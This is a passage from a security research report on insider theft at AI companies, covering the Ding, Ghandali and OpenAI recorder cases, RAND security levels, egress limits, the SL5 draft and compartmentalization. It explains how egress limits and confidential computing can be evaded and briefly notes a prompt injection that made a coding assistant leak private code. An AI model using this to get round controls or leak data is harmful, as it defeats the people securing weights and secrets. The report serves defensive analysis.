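On December 2, 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google detected the upload. On December 8 he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He also signed an affidavit stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything confidential, but the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier were still in his first account.

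Google seems to have accepted this. The indictment mentions no further action for three weeks, and Ding kept his access to the network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, and so after he had signed the affidavit. By the time he resigned, he had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

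Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It is unclear who told the company. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past network activity, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. If Google had run the same search on December 8, it would probably have found the uploads before he made another copy.

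Detection took about eighteen and a half months if measured to the December 8 interview, and just over nineteen if measured to the discovery of the main theft. Ding's own publicity shortened the lag. The Wire China quotes Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who follows Chinese economic espionage, as saying that Ding "went on a marketing spree". The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before his flight, which he might have caught if he had drawn less attention.

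Google also reviewed camera footage from the entrance to Ding's building. On December 4, 6 and 8, another employee had scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding was at work when he was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes this person as one of Ding's former interns. The third scan was on the day Ding signed the affidavit.

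Google had a control designed for this situation, an "Impossible Location Signal" that was raised when an employee's badge and network login came from different places. The indictment describes the signal but does not say that Ding set it off. It might not have been triggered if he did not log in on those three days, or it might have contributed to the December interview. Google also automatically limited the network access of employees who traveled to China, but that did not stop the upload on December 2.

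### Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation.

Much of Ding's defense was that Google's security was weak. His lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labeled its confidential files incoherently. Prosecutors said that Google had restricted the trade secrets to people whose jobs involved them. Both claims may be true, because the 105 documents at issue were only about a twelfth of what Ding took. The jury evidently considered Google's measures reasonable, but reasonableness is a low standard. If the defense's figure is accurate, compartmentalization did almost nothing to protect many of the other documents.

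The lawyers also argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell what he had copied. He was still convicted on the theft counts, because the offense depends on intent. Prosecutors had a document, sent by Ding to a Zhisuan chat group, that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft verdicts stand in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

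To prove the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to link the theft to a benefit for the Chinese government. Their evidence for this came mostly from late 2023, although the uploads had ended by May. In November Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese policies on AI, and in December he prepared an application to a talent program in Shanghai. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described planned sales to Chinese government agencies and universities.

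Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Judge Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. To address this, prosecutors cited the December download, which they called part of the same crime. Chhabria had already objected that Ding was only moving files he had stolen months before, and prosecutors had not told the jury that the download was a theft.

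On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to work for the government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

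This description helped Ding, but it is worrying for employers. A disorganized thief who publicly advertised his start-up still took 14,000 pages from one of the world's richest technology companies, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably do better.

Haitao Xiang applied to a talent program before he downloaded Monsanto's algorithm, whereas Ding prepared his application about nineteen months after his first upload. A search for talent program applications would have found nothing while Ding was copying the files, but a search for competing businesses might have found Rongshu, or later Zhisuan.

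On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today (2026) as $25,000. His prison term is two days shorter than those of JHL's founders, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years.

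Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, the start-up program that hosted the Beijing conference. A MiraclePlus affiliate had agreed to invest in Zhisuan in return for a seven percent stake. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), a law signed in January 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds.

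Sanctions can reach companies that prosecutors can't bring to court, such as the alleged recipients of Philips' X-ray technology. They also don't require the government to convince a jury that an investor knew about the theft, so they are easier to impose but are weaker evidence against the investor.

### Two sisters, a husband and a phone chip

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers over documents about Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. They are Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The charges include conspiracy, trade secret theft and obstruction, and everything in the indictment is an allegation. Most of the documents concern the chip's security and cryptography, but some are training materials that describe its machine learning accelerator.

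According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026), Samaneh sent more than 300 Google files to channels on a foreign messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023, with names such as "Samaneh's Project" and "Soroor's Project". Soroor, a Google intern from March to June 2022, allegedly sent more than 35 files. Khosravi worked for a San Diego company that makes Snapdragon phone chips, and filenames matching Google's documents appeared on his work laptop there.

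Google first caught one of them in June 2022, when its systems detected that Soroor had downloaded internal files to a personal USB drive. She signed an affidavit stating that she had deleted everything and sent nothing to anyone outside the company. Google's data loss prevention software had also logged transfers to the messaging service, so a wider search of her activity could have found those too. It might also have led to her sister, who allegedly continued for another thirteen months.

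Google's systems detected Samaneh's uploads in July 2023. The company interviewed her, revoked her access and fired her that September. It treated Ding less severely in December 2023, perhaps because it knew about only a few of his uploads at the time.

In an affidavit signed on August 18, Samaneh admitted the uploads but denied sharing the files. Prosecutors allege that on the same day someone used a laptop associated with the couple to look up how to delete messages. Another search was for how long a phone company keeps messages "to print out for court".

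Losing access to Google's network did not end the alleged scheme. From late August, someone used Samaneh's phone to photograph Khosravi's computer screens while they showed his employer's confidential documents. Someone used the phone to take about 24 more photographs on December 6, the night before the couple flew to Iran. While they were there, someone opened at least 19 of the pictures on her laptop. When the FBI searched their home in March 2024, agents found a laptop containing more than 800 photographs of screens with material from Google or Khosravi's employer. Software that inspects outgoing files cannot detect someone photographing a screen.

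Samaneh also found another job in the industry, becoming a security researcher at a chip company in Santa Clara, where Soroor already worked. This was in May 2024, eight months after Google fired her and within about two months of the FBI search. Khosravi kept his job until August 2025. The indictment does not say what either employer knew. The FBI may have asked them not to act, as it asked Genentech, or they may not have known. If they didn't know, vetting failed because the result of one company's internal investigation never reached the next.

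The full title of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* also mentions Iran, but prosecutors did not charge economic espionage. The indictment describes people opening files in Iran, which is different from giving them to its government. It is unclear why the three allegedly wanted the documents, though the files on the work laptops suggest they might have hoped to use the documents in their own jobs.

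### Accusations at xAI and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued former engineer Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential information about its Grok models before a move to OpenAI. The accusation resembles Pfizer's against its departing statistician, and both employers made their accusations in civil suits.

The most unusual case is the alleged bugging of OpenAI. According to the criminal complaint, as reported in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference* (Kanchwala, 2026), staff found an audio recorder in the executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30, 2026. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted.

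Investigators suspect Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025 and was not authorized to enter that room. They allege that before September 28 he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the leadership sat. A chatbot account linked to his spouse allegedly asked how to build a "continuous audio recorder". On October 5, according to the complaint, he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found his bag in another room with a second, similar recorder inside.

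The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and he is presumed innocent unless convicted. He faces up to five years in prison, half the maximum for a single count of trade secret theft. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). That is reassuring about the weights, but algorithmic secrets could still have been exposed, because the room regularly hosted discussions of proprietary research.

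The two-day detection lag was shorter than in any of the biotech cases. The first warning came when somebody found an object, though it is unclear whether staff were looking for it. As at Genentech, electronic records became useful once there was a suspect. Camera footage allegedly showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, and the questions he had typed into the workplace tool were still available.

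### How the AI cases compare with biotech

| Insider | Material | Route | Detection lag | First warning | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | AI chip and data center designs | Personal cloud accounts | About 18½ months | Alert about a late upload | His own start-up |
| Soroor Ghandali, Google (charged only) | Phone chip documents | Messaging service, USB drive | About 3 months | Alert about the USB drive | Unclear |
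| Samaneh Ghandali, Google (charged only) | Phone chip documents | Messaging service | About 23 months | Alert about uploads | Unclear |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (charged only) | Conversations | Hidden recorder | About 2 days | Staff found the device | Unclear |

Much like the material in the biotech cases, the material stolen in the Google cases consists of documents that explain how to build something and take up little storage. Even at a megabyte a page, Ding's 14,000 pages would fill only 14 gigabytes, about 1.4 percent of a terabyte. A cap on outgoing data would help as little here as in the biotech cases.

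No one in the Google cases or the OpenAI case was accused of taking a frontier model's weights, so the cases don't directly test the controls that protect weights. The lack of such accusations doesn't show that those controls work. Weights may be harder to take, or insiders may have had less use for them without the computing power to run them. A company that lost its weights might also keep quiet about it, especially if it had no suspect to prosecute.

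The methods used to take information in the Google cases are mostly newer versions of those in the biotech cases. Yu Xue sent GSK files to her personal email account in 2012. Ding used a personal cloud account, as the Pfizer statistician and Yunhai Li allegedly or admittedly did at around the same time. The photographs and the hidden recorder are a more serious problem because they capture information without moving a company file. Xanthe Lam's coaching calls on Skype also gave JHL information without moving a file.

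Monitoring software gave the first warning for all three Google insiders, but is known to have done so in only two of the eleven biotech cases. However, all three alerts came from one company with unusually large technical resources, and two of the three Google cases are untested in court. The lags of 18 and 23 months are also much closer to those at Genentech and Sanofi than to Pfizer's six days.

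In all three cases Google responded to the alert with an interview, an affidavit or both. Ding's affidavit was false, and prosecutors say the same of the sisters'. Yunhai Li and Haitao Xiang gave their employers similar false assurances. A signed denial can help prosecutors later, but it doesn't show that an employee is honest, because a thief will sign one too. Google's own logs were better evidence, but in Ding's case the company didn't check them fully until it heard about the conference.

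A lag of nineteen months also has different consequences in AI than in biotech. A procedure for purifying antibodies can stay useful for many years, but a training method may be obsolete in one or two, so some stolen AI secrets will lose their value before anyone can build a product with them. But a rival already training models could use a good method within weeks, so early detection matters more when the recipient is an established AI company than when it is a start-up like Zhisuan, which still needed to raise money and build a supercomputer.

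Ding's motive was similar to Yu Xue's. Both stayed in their jobs while they prepared a company in China, and both sought Chinese government support after the copying had begun or the company existed. Neither case revealed an official who had asked for the secrets. An undeclared business was the clearest warning sign in both cases, and it eventually exposed the full extent of Ding's theft. Looking for one would have helped less with the Ghandalis and Khosravi, whose known jobs were all with ordinary chip companies. Their employers would have had to ask about relatives at competitors, which many innocent engineers in Silicon Valley also have.

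These few cases can't show what kind of person steals from AI companies. Ding is a Chinese national, Alfozan is Saudi, and the other three were born in Iran, though Samaneh Ghandali has been a US citizen since about 2018. Kim found that the Justice Department publicizes cases unevenly, and that applies here too. An American who took a training method to a nearby competitor might never appear in a press release.

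## What security frameworks and AI companies specify for weights and for algorithmic secrets

Security frameworks protect model weights mainly by limiting people's access to the file and how fast data can leave the servers. For algorithmic secrets, they rely mainly on controlling who learns what.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Most of these frameworks use a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two insider threat specialists. From the interviews and published cases, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, ranging from unpatched software to an armed break-in. Five work through people: bribery or persuasion, extortion, placing a trained candidate in a job, gaining leverage over the whole company, and access the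 company has approved.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and defined a security level (SL) that should stop each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in July 2026. The table gives examples of what each level adds.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Added for weights | Added for algorithmic secrets |
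|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Access logs, multifactor authentication | Confidentiality agreements that name the secrets |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 | Storage only on servers | Need-to-know sharing, formal exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals with months and $1 million, or an insider | Few authorized people, hardened interfaces, multiparty authorization | Formal compartments, DLP, UEBA, no removable drives |
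| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state behind them | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, searches at the exit |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state behind them | A completely isolated network | No remote work, no one in two top compartments |

Level 3 is the first level that covers insiders, including disgruntled employees and senior researchers. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because a robust defense against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore be close to level 3 against hackers and still be weak against its own staff. A company at level 2 does not claim to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

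An insider recruited or planted by a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place the main defense against planted employees at level 4 and acknowledge that these employees are still difficult to detect.

The levels summarize expert opinion, and RAND warns against treating them as a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Their views on the top levels ranged from believing that level 3 measures would stop everybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

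### Keeping the weights away from people

At RAND's security level 2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops, and monitors copies across its network. RAND considers this a prerequisite for many other controls, since a company can't protect its weights without knowing where all the copies are.

Level 3 cuts the number of people who can access the weights. The experts disagreed sharply about how small that number should be. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people have access, such as the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

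A hardened interface makes the choice easier because it is a small, carefully reviewed program that lets people use a model without access to the weights file. For example, a researcher could submit a fine-tuning job and get the results back, but the program would have no command for exporting the weights. Level 3 also requires multiparty authorization for sensitive access and testing by an outside team that tries to steal the weights as an insider would.

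Level 4 adds confidential computing, in which hardware decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. Ordinary encryption protects a file on disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to read it from memory. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

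*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for RAND's highest security level, describes gaps that remain in confidential computing. Some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor, and chip makers do not claim that their products withstand physical attacks. Current products also don't prevent someone from combining permitted operations to leak data. Confidential computing is therefore a better defense against an administrator who reads the memory than against a researcher who misuses operations the job allows.

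RAND also recommends independent layers of security (two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5) so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. But none of these layers would protect an extra copy on a less secure machine.

### 185 days for the weights, seven minutes for the documents

An egress limit slows the theft of weights because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. If data can leave at no more than 1 megabit per second, copying the model out would take about 185 days. Copying out a 50-megabyte set of documents at the same rate would take just under seven minutes.

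| Egress limit | 2-terabyte model | Same model compressed to 500 gigabytes | 50 megabytes of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days | 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 4 seconds |
| 1,000 megabits per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Less than a second |

The 185-day figure holds only if the limit covers every route out. If the company caps each of 100 connections at 1 megabit per second but not their total, a thief who can use them all needs less than two days. A portable drive avoids the network altogether, and a pocket-sized one can hold 2 terabytes. The company also has to enforce the limit in hardware, or at least somewhere the thief can't change it, because an administrator could raise a limit set in ordinary software.

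The calculation also assumes that the thief wants the model at full precision. Engineers often quantize a model, storing each parameter in fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, the model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and takes 46 days to copy out, usually with some loss of quality. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the thief can use the whole connection. If legitimate traffic takes half of it, all these times double.

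Insider theft can last longer than 185 days. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for more than eleven months, apparently without anyone noticing. In that time, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second could get the whole model out with about five months to spare. An egress limit therefore works only if somebody also watches the traffic. That should be easier than spotting a few stolen documents, because the thief would have to send nearly 11 gigabytes a day over a constantly full connection.

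Documents are a different matter. Everything Ding took, at most about 14 gigabytes, would pass through the same limit in about 31 hours.

RAND's experts had a heated debate about limiting the rate of output. Some thought it incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have had different uses in mind. At six characters a word, a limit of 1 megabit per second would allow about 20,000 words of plain text per second. That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and it would seriously hinder training one model across several sites.

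Thiergart and colleagues favor a hardware limit but set no number, so the 1 megabit here is only an illustration. They say each company should choose a limit that makes theft infeasible given the size of its model. Their approach depends on the weights being much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. To keep this traffic small, a company could process results next to the model and send out only what people need, for example by removing the long reasoning text the model produces before its answer. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. That exception needs careful guarding, because the limit is supposed to make it unnecessary for employees to carry approved drives out of the building.

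### What the draft SL5 standard asks of staff

The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft, wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, many of which concern insiders.

Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office work to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's security clearance form. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews employees and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

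Staff agreements become stricter with each level. From the third level, employees have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. At the fourth, they also have to give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Xanthe Lam and Ding both broke similar rules on outside work.

The most sensitive operations on protected models and their encryption keys require two-party authorization. At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must be a custodian. The draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for instance by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the secure areas that house the network, and anyone who is not a custodian needs an escort. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden there.

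Two people can still conspire, as Lam and James Quach did at Genentech. NIST's guidance, which the draft builds on, recommends that organizations consider rotating approvers so that a thief can't count on the same partner every time.

The draft also bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. Being able to type a command and see the result right away helps with research but also makes the weights easier to steal. A company must instead test and cryptographically sign every program before it can run on those machines. Researchers can still experiment freely elsewhere on the isolated network, where their programs have no direct access to the weights.

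Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a private company can ever vet its staff well enough for this level without the government's help. They also haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring they want.

### Six routes that matter because people can talk

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for algorithmic secrets. They took 38 from the work on weights and added six, mainly because people can pass on a secret by talking about it or showing it to someone:

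- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of an employee in an apparently innocent conversation
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance devices inside the building
- poisoned training data that later causes a model to leak secrets

The first five can work without anyone moving a company file. About ten weeks after the study appeared, staff reportedly found a recorder behind a television at OpenAI, a clear example of surveillance from inside.

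The researchers consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part separately. The experts used worksheets to judge which attacks were feasible for each class of attacker and whether the proposed defenses would work. The researchers converted the yes-or-no answers into scores from one to five and compared the two sets of scores to find where a security level was too weak or stricter than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

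The workshop participants consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which covers deliberate recruitment as well as employees who say too much at a conference or a party. The participants also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

The size of the lead for human intelligence attacks is hard to judge because the appendix that the study cites for the full scores contains none. The choice of experts may also have affected the scores. Three specialized in human intelligence attacks, while only one was listed as an expert in AI research, the work that the strictest controls would disrupt most.

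### Dividing a secret among the staff

The study's central idea is compartmentalization, which means letting each person know only some of a company's secrets so that a single thief can't take them all.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how the new recipe depends on the data. If the company has no compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop.

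At level 2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who gives her a summary because she doesn't need the recipe itself. This requires almost no resources, but it relies on people using good judgment. The other level 2 measures for staff are similarly modest and include security training, protection for employees who report concerns, and a formal exit procedure.

At Level 3, the company formalizes the custom by giving each compartment a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone from the training team writes Dr. Chen a summary that omits the sensitive details and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. Software could flag an employee who keeps asking for material from other compartments. The company also screens new hires, monitors for unusual behavior, bans personal devices and removable drives for this work, and randomly checks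 desks and devices.

At level 4, two people must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even someone with full control of her team's servers can't read the training team's files. Software tracks the documents she writes from the summary and restricts where she can send them.

Level 4 also requires employees to report relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign travel, and work remotely only from approved locations. Security staff may search their bags when they leave. Mandatory vacations let a colleague take over someone's duties and notice anything odd. The company can also give different people slightly different versions of a document, called a "canary trap", so that a leaked version can be traced to its source.

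At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The two teams are in separate buildings, no one belongs to both, and two people carry the summary across on a controlled drive. Remote work ends completely, and some staff might have to live on site.

Even then, an insider on the training team knows the training recipe. Compartments limit how many secrets one person can take and shorten investigators' list of suspects.

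### AI assistants that know too much

A company's own AI tools can undo its limits on who can see what code. Suppose a coding assistant can search all the company's code, while each engineer is allowed to see only part of it. An engineer who asks for help with a slow training program might get a suggestion copied from another team's secret method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant effectively bypasses access controls, because it has broader permissions than any of the people using it.

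This could happen by accident, or an insider could cause it by asking the right questions. Outsiders might exploit it too. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, reveal source code from private repositories.

The study's level 2 restricts the use of secrets as training data, and level 4 bans assistants that send data to outside vendors. Even under both rules, an assistant on the company's own servers can show one team's code to another. The company can let the assistant retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to see, but the model might still repeat anything it learned in training to anybody. A company with strict compartments might therefore need separate models for some of them, which would be expensive and make each model less useful.

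### Whether the protection is worth the cost

The 20 experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research, hinder collaboration or change the company's culture. They mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed on whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

Experts also disagreed about physical security. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, but most with a background in intelligence considered them essential for defending against a foreign state.

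Thiergart (2025) warned in the talk *Security* that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Government clearances take too long for the industry, and a large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. The draft SL5 standard, dated ten months after the talk, includes a private vetting system partly to avoid these problems.

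A company can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its algorithmic secrets, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That may be a reasonable use of a limited budget, but level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, so the company would leave its secrets exposed to the kind of theft Ding committed.

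The value of a secret also changes over time. A training method that competitors will discover within months hardly justifies years of restrictions, but one that will stay useful for several generations of models might. The study leaves this judgment to the companies, which know their secrets best but would suffer only part of the harm if a dangerous capability spread.

### What the companies have said

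RAND noted in 2024 that AI companies' voluntary safety policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Several companies have since been more specific. The statements below date from 2024 and 2025 and may not describe current practice, because companies revise these policies often.

Anthropic gave the most relevant details in May 2025, when it announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. It justified the bandwidth limits with the same argument about size used in the calculation above.

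The company's Responsible Scaling Policy from that month said these protections were not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. It also excluded insiders working for a state. The first exclusion is large because it leaves out the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's level 3, by contrast, is supposed to stop even a senior researcher. Anthropic deserves some credit for stating the exclusion openly, since readers could otherwise have assumed that two-party authorization protected against everyone.

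In June 2024, OpenAI said that access to the storage holding its research weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research network could send data only to destinations on an approved list. Such a list restricts where data can go but, unlike an egress limit, does not restrict how much can leave. It would therefore not slow down a thief who had found a way to misuse an approved destination.

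Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's security levels according to what a model could do. It recommended level 2, which RAND did not design to stop insiders, for several dangerous capabilities, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research. These were recommendations and did not describe controls already in place.

These commitments mostly covered weights. They included much less about how the companies protected algorithmic secrets, although Google had already learned from the Ding case that insiders take them.

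### Who checks

Outside estimates of the companies' security are scarce and don't quite agree. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated from personal contact with the companies that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with some far behind. He also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which would break one of the basic rules of level 2. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated flatly that no company met level 3. Neither source presented measurements, and both estimates are now more than a year old.

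For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers have probably already adopted most of levels 1 and 2, though this too is an informed guess. Security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the draft SL5 standard, but that doesn't show that their companies follow it. The draft also says that the people named in its acknowledgments do not necessarily endorse all of it.

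A company can have its security tested without publishing the details. RAND's level 2 requires outside reviews, and level 3 requires an elite external team with access to the company's designs and code. The draft SL5 standard is weaker here because it lets a company's own chief security officer certify the secure facilities. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

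California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. The law explicitly covers transfer by people inside or outside the company. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

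SB 53 does not prescribe an egress limit, two-party authorization or any of RAND's levels, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets or their own security. This is sensible because a full description would help a thief, but it leaves the public with less to check. The security provision mentions only weights, so a developer could satisfy it without saying how it protects its training methods.

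## Which controls transfer, tested against the cases

The GSK, Genentech, Merck and Google thefts are good evidence for checking employees' outside businesses, blocking the easy ways to take data out, and searching the activity logs of employees who leave. They are much less useful for deciding how to protect model weights. Most of the best controls for weights are ones that none of these employers is known to have used, so the argument for them rests on engineering and expert judgment.

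The table covers ten controls. In it, "Google" refers to Linwei Ding's theft, and the Merck details are still allegations. Least-privilege access means giving people only the access their jobs require.

| Control | Effect on the four thefts | For weights | For algorithmic secrets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting before hire | Probably none, because each insider had worked there for about three years or more before the first known taking | Helps against planted candidates | Helps against planted candidates | Fairly strong on timing, but rejected applicants leave no record |
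| Disclosure of outside work | Could have shortened GSK, Genentech and Google if someone had checked the answers; little use at Merck | Useful, because it identifies a person to look at | Useful, whatever route the secret takes | Moderate |
| Least-privilege access | Would have reduced the haul, since insiders took files from outside their own work | Strong, because few people need the file | Moderate, because people keep what they work on | Moderate for documents, expert opinion for weights |
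| Two-party authorization | Could have stopped bulk copying at Merck and by James Quach, but not small batches | Strong, unless the two people conspire | Weak, because staff read secrets all day | Weak: none of the four is known to have used it |
| Blocks on drives and personal accounts | Would have closed a main known route in all four | Strong as one layer | Moderate, because photographs and speech remain | Moderate |
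| Behavior monitoring | Late warnings at Merck and Google, none known at GSK or Genentech | Good if few people have access | Poor against slow theft of one's own files | Moderate: staged tests as well as cases |
| Egress limits | None, because the files were too small | Strong if someone also watches the traffic | None | Arithmetic, no cases |
| Compartmentalization | Could have narrowed what each insider reached | Limited, because a thief needs the whole file anyway | Probably the best control, and the most expensive | Weak: expert opinion and inference |
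| Exit review with device checks | Could have helped at Merck and Google; no use against Yu Xue or Xanthe Lam, who stayed | Usually too late | Can limit use, but cannot erase knowledge | Moderate |
| Legal deterrence | Failed in all four | Weak against states | Some value against companies that receive secrets | Weak, because people whom the law deterred leave no record |

### Checking people more than once

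Vetting may do more good than these cases suggest, because rejected applicants never become defendants. But a hiring check goes out of date. A company that repeated it every 18 months, the longest interval in the draft SL5 standard, would have checked Yu Xue at least twice between the registration of Renopharma in July 2012 and her arrest. It might still have found nothing, because a partner held her shares.

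Genentech and Google both had rules against competing work, and both rules failed, more likely because nobody checked employees' answers than because disclosure is useless. Forensic evidence that Genentech later gave the court suggests that Lam's company laptop had access to a JHL email account. On Sunday, May 11, 2014, she apparently used it to print JHL test results at home. A company can check its own laptops for a competitor's email account without prying into employees' private lives.

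California law lets an employer forbid competing work for as long as the person remains an employee, as a state appeals court held in *Techno-Lite v. Emcod* in 2020.

### Blocking one route and leaving another

Blocks on drives and personal accounts would have interfered with a main known route in all four thefts. No other control in the table has such a consistent record, but blocking one route can leave others open. Pfizer disabled USB drives, and its statistician allegedly used Google Drive. After Google cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access, someone allegedly used her phone to photograph the screens of her husband's work computer.

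A block is worth having if the remaining routes are slower or better watched. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, more than 2,000 of the pages Ding took contained Google's AI trade secrets. Photographing 2,000 pages at ten seconds each would take less than six hours, which is inconvenient but not much of an obstacle. Nobody can photograph two terabytes of weights, so the same block protects a model far better than a method.

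### Who gets to see what

Least privilege limits people's access to what their jobs require, and compartmentalization reorganizes those jobs so that they require less access.

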